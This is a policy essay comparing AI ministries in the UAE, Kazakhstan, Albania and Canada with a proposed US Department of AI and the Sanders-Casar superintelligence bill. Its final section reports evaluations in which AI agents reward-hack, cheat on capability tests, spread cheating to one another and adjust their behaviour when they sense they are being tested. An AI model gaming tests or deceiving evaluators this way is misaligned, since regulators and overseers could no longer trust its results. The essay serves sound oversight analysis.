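|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | October 2017 | Appointed a minister of state for AI | Title |
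| Canada | 2025 | Appointed an AI minister | Title |
| Albania | September 2025 | Named a chatbot "virtual minister" | Title, held by software |
| Kazakhstan | September 2025 | Converted its digital ministry into a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development | Renamed ministry |
| Britain | July 2026 | Appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet | Title |
| Armenia | Proposed | Would add AI to the name of its high-tech ministry | Renamed ministry, if adopted |

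The table leaves out more junior posts. France and Ireland, for example, have both put AI in the titles of junior ministers.

Press reports often mistake ministerial posts for ministries. Fergana's *Kazakhstan Establishes Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development* and Asia-Plus' *Kazakhstan establishes Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development* both credit the UAE with the first AI ministry, in 2017, although the UAE only appointed a minister of state. Kantipur reports that Britain set up a separate AI ministry. Anyone who counted AI ministries from the news would therefore include at least two that don't exist, and would probably overestimate how fast the idea is spreading.

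Armenia could also get a ministry with AI in its name. Operative Information Center's *Armenia to establish ministry of artificial intelligence* describes a proposed amendment to the law on the structure of the government. Despite the article's title, the amendment would expand an existing ministry, the Ministry of High-Tech Industry, which would become the Ministry of High-Tech Industry and Artificial Intelligence and be responsible for state policy on AI and cloud computing. It is unclear whether Armenia has adopted the amendment. If it has, the ministry's new responsibility for AI matters less than whether it also gained any power to inspect or penalise firms.

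### The Emirati minister of state

The UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, created the post of AI minister in October 2017 and gave it to Omar Al Olama, then 27. The stated aim was to make the UAE the country best prepared for AI. In 2020, during the pandemic, the title was expanded to include the digital economy and remote work. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* lists Al Olama as Minister of State for AI, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications, and Kantipur still listed him in the job in July 2026.

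A minister of state in the UAE sits in cabinet but usually has no ministry. Al Olama has a supporting office, but neither newspaper mentions any power to demand information from AI companies, fine them or stop a product. By mid-2025 the country had no general AI law for a minister to enforce, and a 2021 law had put a separate office in charge of protecting personal data. The post therefore overlapped with few existing powers, which probably made it easy to create.

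Several things have happened in Emirati AI since 2017:

- In 2019 the government adopted a strategy to become one of the leading AI nations by 2031.
- In the same year the country established the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a research university for graduate students.
- According to Kantipur, Al Olama introduced a policy that every ministry must have a chief AI officer, and led a programme to train 100,000 programmers and encourage start-ups.

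It is hard to say how much of this the UAE owes to having an AI minister. The university and the strategy needed money and the rulers' support, and the country had plenty of both. The individual emirates also have their own programmes. Abu Dhabi, for instance, plans to have the world's first government run entirely with AI by 2027, and a federal minister can't take credit for that.

Of these measures, the chief AI officers are the most likely to have a real effect. A minister without a department can't direct other ministries, but an official inside each ministry can keep asking what happened to last year's plan. But the numbers of officers appointed and programmers trained are outputs, and don't show whether public services improved. These measures also all aim to spread AI. The minister's post in effect has a mandate to promote AI, with no matching duty to limit its harms.

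In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. According to The National, he wanted it to support decisions, analyse them immediately and give technical advice. An adviser has no vote, so this takes no formal power from anyone. But if dozens of boards come to rely on one system, they may all repeat the same mistake. Arranging independent tests of the system would be an obvious job for an AI minister, but the announcement, at least as reported, didn't mention any.

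### Kazakhstan converts a ministry

Kazakhstan's change was more substantial. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev announced the new ministry in his annual address on 8 September 2025, and the decree took effect ten days later. According to Korzhumbekova's *Kazakhstan Creates Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development*, the decree converted the Ministry of Digital Development, Innovation and Aerospace Industry into the new ministry. Responsibility for innovation went to the Ministry of Science and Higher Education, and the government had to divide the staff. The new ministry's name also omits aerospace, but reports of the decree don't mention a transfer of that work.

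Tokayev's stated aim, quoted by Fergana, was to restructure public administration for a "new technological order" by "dramatically increasing its transparency, efficiency, and human-centeredness". He told the government to bring AI into every sector of the economy and to combine its digital projects in one national strategy, Digital Qazaqstan. The reasons Fergana quotes do not include limiting harm.

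Before the decree, a Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Innovation Development had handled AI in Kazakhstan, and many of the same people stayed. Zhaslan Madiyev, who had run the old ministry, became the new minister. One of his deputies served from November 2024 until June 2026, according to Караван's *Гиззат Байтурсынов назначен вице-министром искусственного интеллекта и цифрового развития РК* (2026), so he kept his post through the conversion. This continuity meant the ministry could keep working while it changed its name, whereas Germany's new digital ministry spent most of its first year waiting for staff and IT.

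Rank was probably the most important change, because a deputy prime minister is better placed than an ordinary minister to get other ministries to cooperate. Tokayev wanted a specialist with that rank to run the ministry, and Madiyev got it. Astana TV's *Жаслан Мәдиев қызметінде қалды* (2026) reports that Madiyev kept both jobs when the president made new appointments in September 2026.

A year later, the results were mixed by Madiyev's own account. The cabinet reviewed progress on Digital Qazaqstan on 6 October 2026 (Номад, *В Правительстве рассмотрели исполнение поручений Президента по реализации мероприятий стратегии Digital Qazaqstan*, 2026). That month, Madiyev told a government meeting that the regions were adopting "smart city" technology, including infrastructure for drones, water management and AI that diagnoses disease (Басенова, *Жаслан Мадиев рассказал как продвигается цифровизация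 регионов*, 2026). But he said there was still no systematic approach, and that regions were developing separate systems that didn't connect. He praised Astana, the capital, and said Almaty was moving to the same model.

Smart city systems covered 25% of the urban population. Madiyev plans to reach 50% in 2027 and 70% in 2028. These targets are specific enough to check, but they measure how many people live where the technology is in use, not whether ambulances arrive sooner or diagnoses are more accurate.

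### Kazakhstan's AI law and its enforcer

Unlike the UAE in 2017, Kazakhstan passed an AI law soon after creating its ministry. Tokayev signed it in November 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it sorts AI systems by risk and bans some uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and manipulating them without their knowledge. It also requires companies to label AI-generated content. A companion law added fines for violations.

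The same ministry leads on AI policy under this law, promotes the technology and is responsible for protecting personal data. Kazakhstan therefore lacks the separation that Germany made when it gave most enforcement of the AI Act to the Bundesnetzagentur.

If a hospital's AI system missed tumours, for example, Madiyev's ministry might have to suspend a technology it has promised the cabinet it will spread. The system might also run on computers the ministry helped pay for. Carrigan linked such conflicts to worse performance.

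The ministry's plans also suggest that it is concentrating on infrastructure. Madiyev's strategy starts with energy and computing infrastructure and builds up through chips and cloud services, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s AI Strategy* (2026). Kantipur reports that he has also pushed for the largest supercomputing centre in Central Asia. A country that wants its own AI industry has good reason to start with infrastructure, but the firms the ministry should supervise are then likely to be its partners in building data centres.

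Reports of the decree mention the redistribution of staff but no new money. Even a total budget would reveal little about oversight, because the ministry also runs the state's digital services. To tell whether the ministry suffers from budget capture, outsiders would need to know how many people check AI systems and how many build or promote them.

It is also unclear whether the ministry has penalised anyone under the AI law. This is only weak evidence against the ministry, because the law has been in force for less than eleven months.

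### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for public services. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of the new government in charge of public procurement, the contracts the state awards to private companies.

Rama's reason was corruption. He promised that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Corruption is a real problem in Albania, and the EU, which the country hopes to join by 2030, is pressing it to act. A program could plausibly help, for example by checking thousands of tenders for suspiciously similar bids.

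Diella first appeared in parliament on 18 September, when the government played a video of the avatar saying it was "not here to replace people, but to help them", as Channels TV's *‘I’m Not Here To Replace People,’ Albania’s AI Minister Speaks To Parliament* reports. Opposition lawmakers banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications quoted by DW, thought the avatar was a political distraction because the opposition debated it instead of the government's programme.

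A month later, DW found no evidence that Diella made any real decisions. It still greeted visitors to e-Albania and gave simple answers. The government had published nothing about its training data, its code or the people supervising it. In August 2026 the government still planned for Diella to eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders. It said Diella's decisions would be auditable but had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

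The promises have since become more modest. At the United Nations in September 2026, Rama said Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). In November the government presented a new system of centralised procurement in which technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions. The Media and Information Agency's government page *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* describes a specialised body that will plan and carry out purchases for ministries, with help from UNOPS, the UN's procurement organisation. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, "Gjoni", to work alongside Diella.

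The purchasing body seems much more likely than either avatar to change how Albania spends money. It has specialists and a defined job, and ministries can use it when they plan their budgets.

### Who is responsible for Diella?

Prime Minister Edi Rama is responsible for Diella, at least for the system as a whole. Article 2 of the decree of 12 September 2025 gives the prime minister responsibility for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, in AI World's translation. President Bajram Begaj had appointed only the prime minister that day, and Diella was not among the other cabinet members he approved three days later. Asked whether the arrangement broke the constitution, Begaj stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post, Courthouse News reports. Rama told parliament that the decree made Diella part of his responsibilities, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in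 the Assembly*.

Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. They argued that the government had created a new ministerial structure, and given it powers, with no basis in the constitution or existing law. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasoning on 9 November.

According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court reasoned roughly as follows:

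1. Diella is a program. It has no legal capacity and can't act independently, so the rules on who may become a minister don't apply to it.
2. It isn't a ministry either, because it has no organisation, no finances of its own and no independent legal responsibility.
3. The disputed provisions affect only the prime minister and create no new powers or structures.
4. The court therefore could not review them in the way the lawmakers had asked.

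Two judges disagreed and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

The court let the decrees stand because, in its view, they had created nothing. It also stressed that using AI can't create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, responsibility or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

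That principle should help a company that loses a contract unfairly. If Diella wrongly marked the company's bid as incomplete, the public body that awarded the contract presumably could not blame the software, because that body still held the legal power to award it. But the court was not deciding a tender dispute, so nobody knows how this would work in practice. The company would also need to find out that the mistake was Diella's, which would be difficult if the government kept the system's workings secret.

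In a separate dispute, the actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the Diella avatar uses, sued the government. She says she agreed to their use only for the assistant on e-Albania, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*. The government denies misusing her face and voice.

### The agency that built Diella

Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella and runs e-Albania. Prosecutors accuse the agency's senior officials of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. IntelliNews, drawing on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

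The agency's director and deputy director face charges of breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. Prosecutors placed both under house arrest and accused eight people in total, according to Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI*. Prosecutors had not indicted anyone by August 2026, so no court has tested the evidence at trial. The contract for developing Diella was not among the suspect tenders. Rama has defended the agency's record, arguing that online services ended queues at government offices and saved people money.

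The case exposes a weakness in the plan for Diella even if every defendant is innocent. AKSHI buys a lot of technology, so a program that monitors state purchases should monitor AKSHI's, and AKSHI would then be operating the software that checks its own contracts. Ukraine's digital ministry has a similar problem when it has to judge its own products, but AKSHI's interest in the result is more direct.

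The alleged method would also have been difficult for software to detect. According to Tirana Times, prosecutors say the suspects used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their appeals against AKSHI's tenders. They suspect that someone kidnapped one technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he dropped more than a dozen appeals. A program that reads procurement files could not distinguish a company that was threatened from one that changed its mind. A good program might flag so many withdrawals as unusual, but somebody would still have to interview the entrepreneur, protect him and make arrests, as human investigators did in this case.

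### Testing the three cases for symbolic adoption

The table applies the same evidence to all three countries. "None reported" means only that the accounts cited here mention none.

| | Legal powers | Staff | Money | Acts of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, minister of state | A seat in cabinet, with no reported powers over firms | A supporting office | No separate budget reported | None reported |
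| Kazakhstan, ministry | Leads on policy under the AI law | Mostly from the old ministry | No new money reported | None reported |
| Albania, Diella | None of its own | None of its own | None of its own | None reported |

Diella's appointment as a minister is about as clear a case of symbolic adoption as one could find, because the Constitutional Court's description of what Diella lacks nearly matches the definition of the term. The software may still prove useful, and Albania's AI policy doesn't depend on it. At a forum in September 2026, which the minister for the economy and innovation also attended, Rama announced that a national AI programme was in preparation, according to Media and Information Agency's *Forumi i Dytë i Inovacionit, zhvillimi i Inteligjencës Artificiale dhe transformimi teknologjik*.

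Kazakhstan's ministry is more than a symbol, since it has an organisation, a senior minister and a law. These do not show that it oversees AI companies, because a powerful ministry can use nearly all of its power to promote an industry.

The Emirati post is harder to classify. It looks symbolic if judged as oversight, but the government never claimed that oversight was its purpose. Sheikh Mohammed wanted to attract attention and investment and to get ministries to use AI, and a well-known minister with a seat in cabinet may have helped with all three. Another country would be mistaken to copy the title and expect it to restrain anyone.

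Journalists in the UAE and Kazakhstan work under tighter restrictions than those in Britain or Germany, and a ministry might settle a problem with a company without announcing it. The lack of reported enforcement is therefore weaker evidence that none took place. But secret enforcement does little to deter other companies or reassure the public.

Kazakhstan's ministry opened in September 2025, so by White and Dunleavy's estimate it will need until at least September 2027 to settle. The Emirati post is nine years old and would probably have begun to develop into a regulator by now if it were going to. So far, its title has expanded only to include the digital economy and remote work.

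## Canada's AI minister and the proposed US Department of Artificial Intelligence

Canada's AI minister, like the Emirati one, has a seat in cabinet but no ministry. Prime Minister Mark Carney created the post of Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation in May 2025 and gave it to Evan Solomon, a former journalist. By contrast, the Department of Artificial Intelligence that two American lawmakers proposed in September 2026 would have strong powers over AI companies, but so far it exists only in a bill.

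### A minister inside the industry department

Solomon's officials work in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, which has its own minister. Carney also made Solomon responsible for a development agency that gives loans and grants to businesses in southern Ontario to help them grow.

Creating the post took few powers from anyone else. The industry minister kept the rest of the department. The Privacy Commissioner, who reports to Parliament, still investigates the misuse of personal data. Under the main privacy law for businesses, the commissioner has to go to court to make a recommendation binding. If a chatbot company mishandled Canadians' conversations, the commissioner would investigate, though Solomon could call the company's executives to a meeting.

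Canada came fairly close to passing an AI law before it had an AI minister. In 2022, the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, and the worst offences could have cost a company 5% of its global revenue. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

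The industry minister would have enforced that law with the help of a commissioner from the same department. Critics objected that a department responsible for promoting AI companies should not also police them. Solomon said in June 2025 that Canada had put too much weight on warnings and regulation, and the government did not plan to reintroduce the Act unchanged.

### Canada's spending on AI

Most of the money behind Canada's AI policy predates the minister. The 2024 federal budget included these amounts, mostly spread over several years:

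| Purpose | C$ million |
|---|---|
| Computing power for researchers and companies | 2,000 |
| Start-ups and the use of AI by businesses | 300 |
| Training for workers whose jobs AI may affect | 50 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 |
| Office of the AI and Data Commissioner | 5.1 |

The last two items, the closest to oversight, make up about 2.3% of the total (55.1 ÷ 2,405.1). The commissioner's office had no law to enforce once the bill lapsed, and excluding it leaves about 2.1% for the institute, which does research and can't compel companies to do anything. Britain set aside 12% of its AI plan's funding for a similar institute, so the higher cost of computers compared with researchers doesn't fully explain Canada's low share.

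The first federal budget after Solomon became minister, in November 2025, promised C$925.6 million over five years for public AI computing, but the government had already set aside C$800 million of that, so only about C$126 million was new. By then Solomon had also signed a non-binding agreement with Cohere, a Toronto AI company, to look for ways to use its products in government. A task force spent 30 days that autumn collecting ideas for a new national strategy, which Solomon had hoped to publish by the end of the year but postponed to 2026.

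Up to the end of 2025, the minister had therefore mostly promoted AI. A binding law passed since then would change that assessment much more than further spending would.

### The department in the American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, which it defines as any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

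It would also regulate "advanced" AI, which means systems trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. A company that wanted to build one would face roughly this sequence:

1. It would have to stop work on such systems as soon as the bill became law.
2. The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules.
3. The company would then need a charter, a kind of licence, from the department.
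4. It would send the department its plans before developing a system.
5. It would need the department's approval before releasing the system to the public.

The last two steps come from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), which also reports that a new board would give the department scientific and technical advice. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

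A common rule of thumb puts training operations at six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25

Meta passed that level in 2024 with the largest version of Llama 3.1, which took almost four times as many operations. The threshold would therefore cover models of a size companies have been building for years, but not a small program that reads X-rays. That fits Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI.

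In Biber's terms the department would be a regulator from the start, since it could stop a product. Solomon has no comparable power.

### Staff, money and other agencies

The department would be a cabinet-level agency, according to Common Dreams. The president nominates the heads of cabinet departments, the Senate confirms them, and Congress funds the departments. Hostile politicians can normally weaken a regulator by leaving posts empty, as the cuts to the EPA showed. Under this bill, vacancies would prolong the pause, so AI companies would have a strong reason to lobby for the department's budget, at least until it opened.

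Conversely, a president who disliked the law could hire a small staff, declare it complete and approve permissive rules. That would end the pause and leave the department weak from its first day.

Staffing the department would also take time, even if done in good faith. Germany's digital ministry was still short of staff after almost a year, even though it inherited most of its posts. An AI department would need people who can test advanced models, and it would compete for them with the companies it regulates. A pause of two years or more seems likely.

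The EPA took over existing pollution offices along with their staff. Reports of this bill mostly describe new functions. The main link they mention to an existing department is work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Some overlap with other agencies seems unavoidable. If a company built a diagnostic tool on a very large model, the Food and Drug Administration might have to approve the tool and the AI department the model. Having two reviews could be useful because the agencies would check for different dangers, but the company would need to know whose decision came first.

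### Would the bill outlaw AI already in use?

The most serious criticism of the drafting concerns a second ban, on systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six of them. They include the ability to:

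- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get round restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

One such trait would be enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy the system, even inside a company.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the ban would make today's leading models illegal. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which said current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The magazine also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A system that automates research would break the ban even if a doubling does not count as "greatly"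 accelerating research.

The charge looks right, judging by the wording Reason quotes. The sponsors could reply that a system with these abilities is dangerous whether or not it is already on sale, and Casar has promoted the ban on precursors as a strength of the bill. But then describing the bill as a ban on superintelligence plus a temporary pause is misleading. If the leading models already have one of the six traits, the department could not legally approve them when the pause ended. Its charters would be useful only for very large models with none of the six traits, and there may be few of those.

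The criminal penalties make the vague wording more worrying because they cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in American criminal law usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. If an engineer warned a manager that a model might be able to deceive its users, and the manager released it without further tests, that could be reckless even if the manager thought the engineer was wrong. Prison is hard to justify in such a case when experts can't agree on what counts as deception by a machine, though many people would want the manager to face some penalty.

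Better drafting could fix much of this. Congress could set a measurable threshold for each trait, or let the department do so, and give companies time to withdraw systems that exceed it. The sponsors have already narrowed one definition. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, while Stan describes the later text as covering only systems that exceed it.

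### The wider debate

Sanders mainly argues that AI companies' leaders admit they are losing control of the technology, so it would be irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Casar adds that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary promises based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't show that the rule should be a permanent ban, since drug companies can't approve their own products either but can still sell those that pass review.

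Some people who worry about AI think the bill goes too far. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, supports an AI agency and perhaps a pause of several years. But Marcus objects that a permanent ban in the United States alone would leave the country behind. Marcus also calls the plan naive about how hard it is to measure AI's abilities and thinks it neglects the harms AI already causes.

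Marcus prefers a proposal by Anthony Aguirre that would let companies build more powerful general systems once they had shown a capable, independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. This would give companies a reason to invest in safety, but it would also depend heavily on the authority's judgement. Under a permanent ban, a secretary friendly to the companies could not approve a dangerous system, because only Congress could change the law. Aguirre's version is probably better for someone who expects the department to stay competent and independent, but anyone who expects a future president to treat it as the EPA's opponents have treated the EPA has a reason to prefer the ban.

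The bill would start the domestic pause without waiting for an international agreement, which some people in the industry want first. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, lists agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world as part of the plan. A pause might make an American offer to China more credible, but it would also give away something American negotiators could have traded. President Trump rejects the whole approach. That September he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

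### The same powers without a new department

Several other proposals would use existing departments. A Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley in 2025 (text on congress.wiki) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. A draft from Rep. Obernolte's office would formally establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government's standards institute, also part of Commerce, write guidelines for AI agents.

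| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New department | Bans, a pause, charters and approval before release |
| Hawley's bill | Department of Energy | No deployment by developers who fail to comply, and fines of at least $1 million a day |
| Obernolte's draft | Centre in the Department of Commerce | Governance of the most advanced models, with a role for independent verifiers |
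| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards institute in the Department of Commerce | Voluntary guidelines |

Hawley's bill shows that Congress could make companies hand over information and keep a non-compliant product off the market without creating a new department. The Energy Department would have to start the bill's programme within 90 days, much faster than anyone could build a new department. The Energy Department also has national laboratories with experience of dangerous technologies.

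A new department would not guarantee strong powers either. In June 2026 a House member introduced a separate bill for a Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence. AIP's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors. A department with such a broad name could easily promote the technology as well as regulate it.

### What a department would lose by not promoting AI

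Sanders and Casar's proposed department would largely avoid the conflict between promoting AI and restraining it. The Commerce Department exists partly to help American business, so a regulator inside it would have colleagues with the opposite aim. Carrigan's findings suggest that staff in a separate department would be surer of their priorities.

Regulators can be captured even when they have no duty to promote the industry. Once the department had chartered a few companies, those companies might ask for rules that newcomers could not afford to follow. Officials would deal with the same few firms every week and might later want jobs there. A charter system makes this risk worse because it divides the industry into insiders and outsiders.

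A department that only restrained AI would also have few natural allies. The EPA's grants to states and cities probably help explain why Congress refused to halve the agency's budget for 2026. An AI department without grants would have little to offer a senator whose state wanted data-centre jobs. Its secretary would also sit in cabinet with colleagues who want more powerful AI for defence, science and trade. Brazil's environment ministry did best against opposing ministries when it had the president's support, and a US president could dismiss an AI secretary at any time.

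Companies might also share less information with officials who could send their managers to prison. This would matter less than in Britain, where the AI Security Institute depends on companies' goodwill, because the department could demand plans and refuse approval. The endorsements from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff suggest that the department could recruit at least some people who know how the companies work.

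A regulator can also come under pressure to promote its industry years after it is created. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974 to regulate nuclear power and gave the job of developing it to another agency. Fifty years later, Congress told the commission to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. An AI department might face the same demand much sooner, since far more businesses already depend on AI.

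### After the November 2026 elections

The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress and will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both houses in November, so its sponsors can reintroduce it under friendlier leaders. Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed starting with a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, which means AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He suggested that some Republicans might support it. Asked how the ban would work, he referred to the larger bill, but Reason notes that the larger bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

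A pared-down bill might well leave out the department, the slowest and most expensive part of the plan. But AI companies do much of their research on internal systems that outsiders never see, so enforcing the ban would still require a public body with the right to inspect those systems and staff who could tell whether a model was helping with research or running it.

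## How AI differs from pollution as a thing to oversee

The strongest evidence that a public body can reduce harm comes from air pollution and deforestation, which governments can measure from outside with monitors and satellites. An inspector looking for recursive self-improvement inside an AI company has no comparable instrument. AI also changes faster than pollution does, the most advanced systems come from only a few companies, and a model is easier to move across a border than a factory.

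### Measurement

A tonne of sulphur dioxide is the same quantity everywhere, and most governments compile inventories of their countries' emissions. The study of climate ministries in 169 countries was possible only because such figures exist.

The closest equivalent for AI is a test result. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to publish safety tests of leading models. One test covers reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Gray Swan ran 20 models as agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs that involved reward hacking. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

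| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These results are especially useful because, as Eastmoney points out, most public safety data come from developers' own tests. Google's models range from 8% to 63%, so a ministry would have to judge each model rather than each company. But the percentages apply only to Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, and other tests can produce very different results.

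*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of the same set of hacking exercises. One found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, while the other two found it in 3.4% and 37.1% of successful attempts. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that its own counts of cheating are detections by its current tool and not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". When Kouremetis gave 22 models increasingly stern orders not to cheat, the overall rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

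A model that passes a test alone may also behave quite differently in a team, whereas a clean factory does not start polluting because the one next door does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

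Cheating can also make capability tests unreliable. Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may appear to have a skill when it has only exploited the test. In Kouremetis's exercises, models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. A ministry that restricted models above a certain level of hacking ability could therefore restrict some that were only good at finding the test answers.

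Paul Christiano, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and helped to invent a standard method for training AI on human ratings, said in a lecture that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He said they already adjust their behaviour to what they predict an evaluator wants.

Regulators have dealt before with products that behave differently under test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions mainly during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, in the same units as in the laboratory. There is no equally good way to check how AI behaves outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported,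 and rates 121 of them as severe and 1,468 as causing no real damage. The site labels them "Reports, not verified events". Nobody knows how many agents worked without incident in the same period, so a rise in reports could mean that agents are behaving worse or that more of them are in use.

It would therefore be unwise to judge an AI ministry by whether it halves the national rate of cheating. Parliament could more reasonably hold it to these:

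- the share of major models that outsiders tested before release, using tests the developers had not seen
- whether companies reported serious incidents on time, along with how much people used the systems
- how often a bad result led a company to delay, change or withdraw a model.

Dividing incident counts by the figures for use would give incident rates. If severe incidents rose from 100 to 150 while use doubled, the rate would fall by a quarter. The first measure is only an output, but a ministry without real access to the companies would struggle to score well on it.

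### Speed

The EPA takes almost four years to issue an economically significant rule after it first appears on the government's agenda, compared with 2.5 years for the average American agency, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). GAO's *Clean Air Rulemaking* (1995) found that the average was more than three years around 1990, and some rules took nine. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives an average of 2.5 years for significant rules from the EPA's air office.

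Enforcement takes longer still. The deadlines that Congress set in 1970 for cleaner cars, for example, slipped from the mid-1970s to the 1980s.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026, with at least four numbered versions in between (5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 6.1), so the average gap was at most three months. At this pace, one company would release about 16 versions in the time the EPA takes to write one major rule. The gaps are shorter across the industry. Gray Swan dates five new models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind between 10 and 18 November 2026.

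Test results go out of date just as quickly. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests of five models, including GPT-5.4. AISI published its findings in July 2026, and by November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2, which may cheat more or less often than GPT-5.4.

This comparison exaggerates the problem in one respect, because a good rule doesn't have to name a particular model. The American limit on fine particles applies to a factory that opens tomorrow, and a duty to report serious incidents within three days would apply to future AI models too. Rules tied to a technical threshold become outdated sooner. The threshold of 10^25 operations in the Sanders and Casar bill already covers models from 2024.

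Environmental rules often last because they limit an outcome, such as the concentration of a pollutant. AI regulators will find it harder to do the same while they lack a reliable way to measure the outcome they want to limit. They will probably have to rely more on duties to test, report and admit inspectors.

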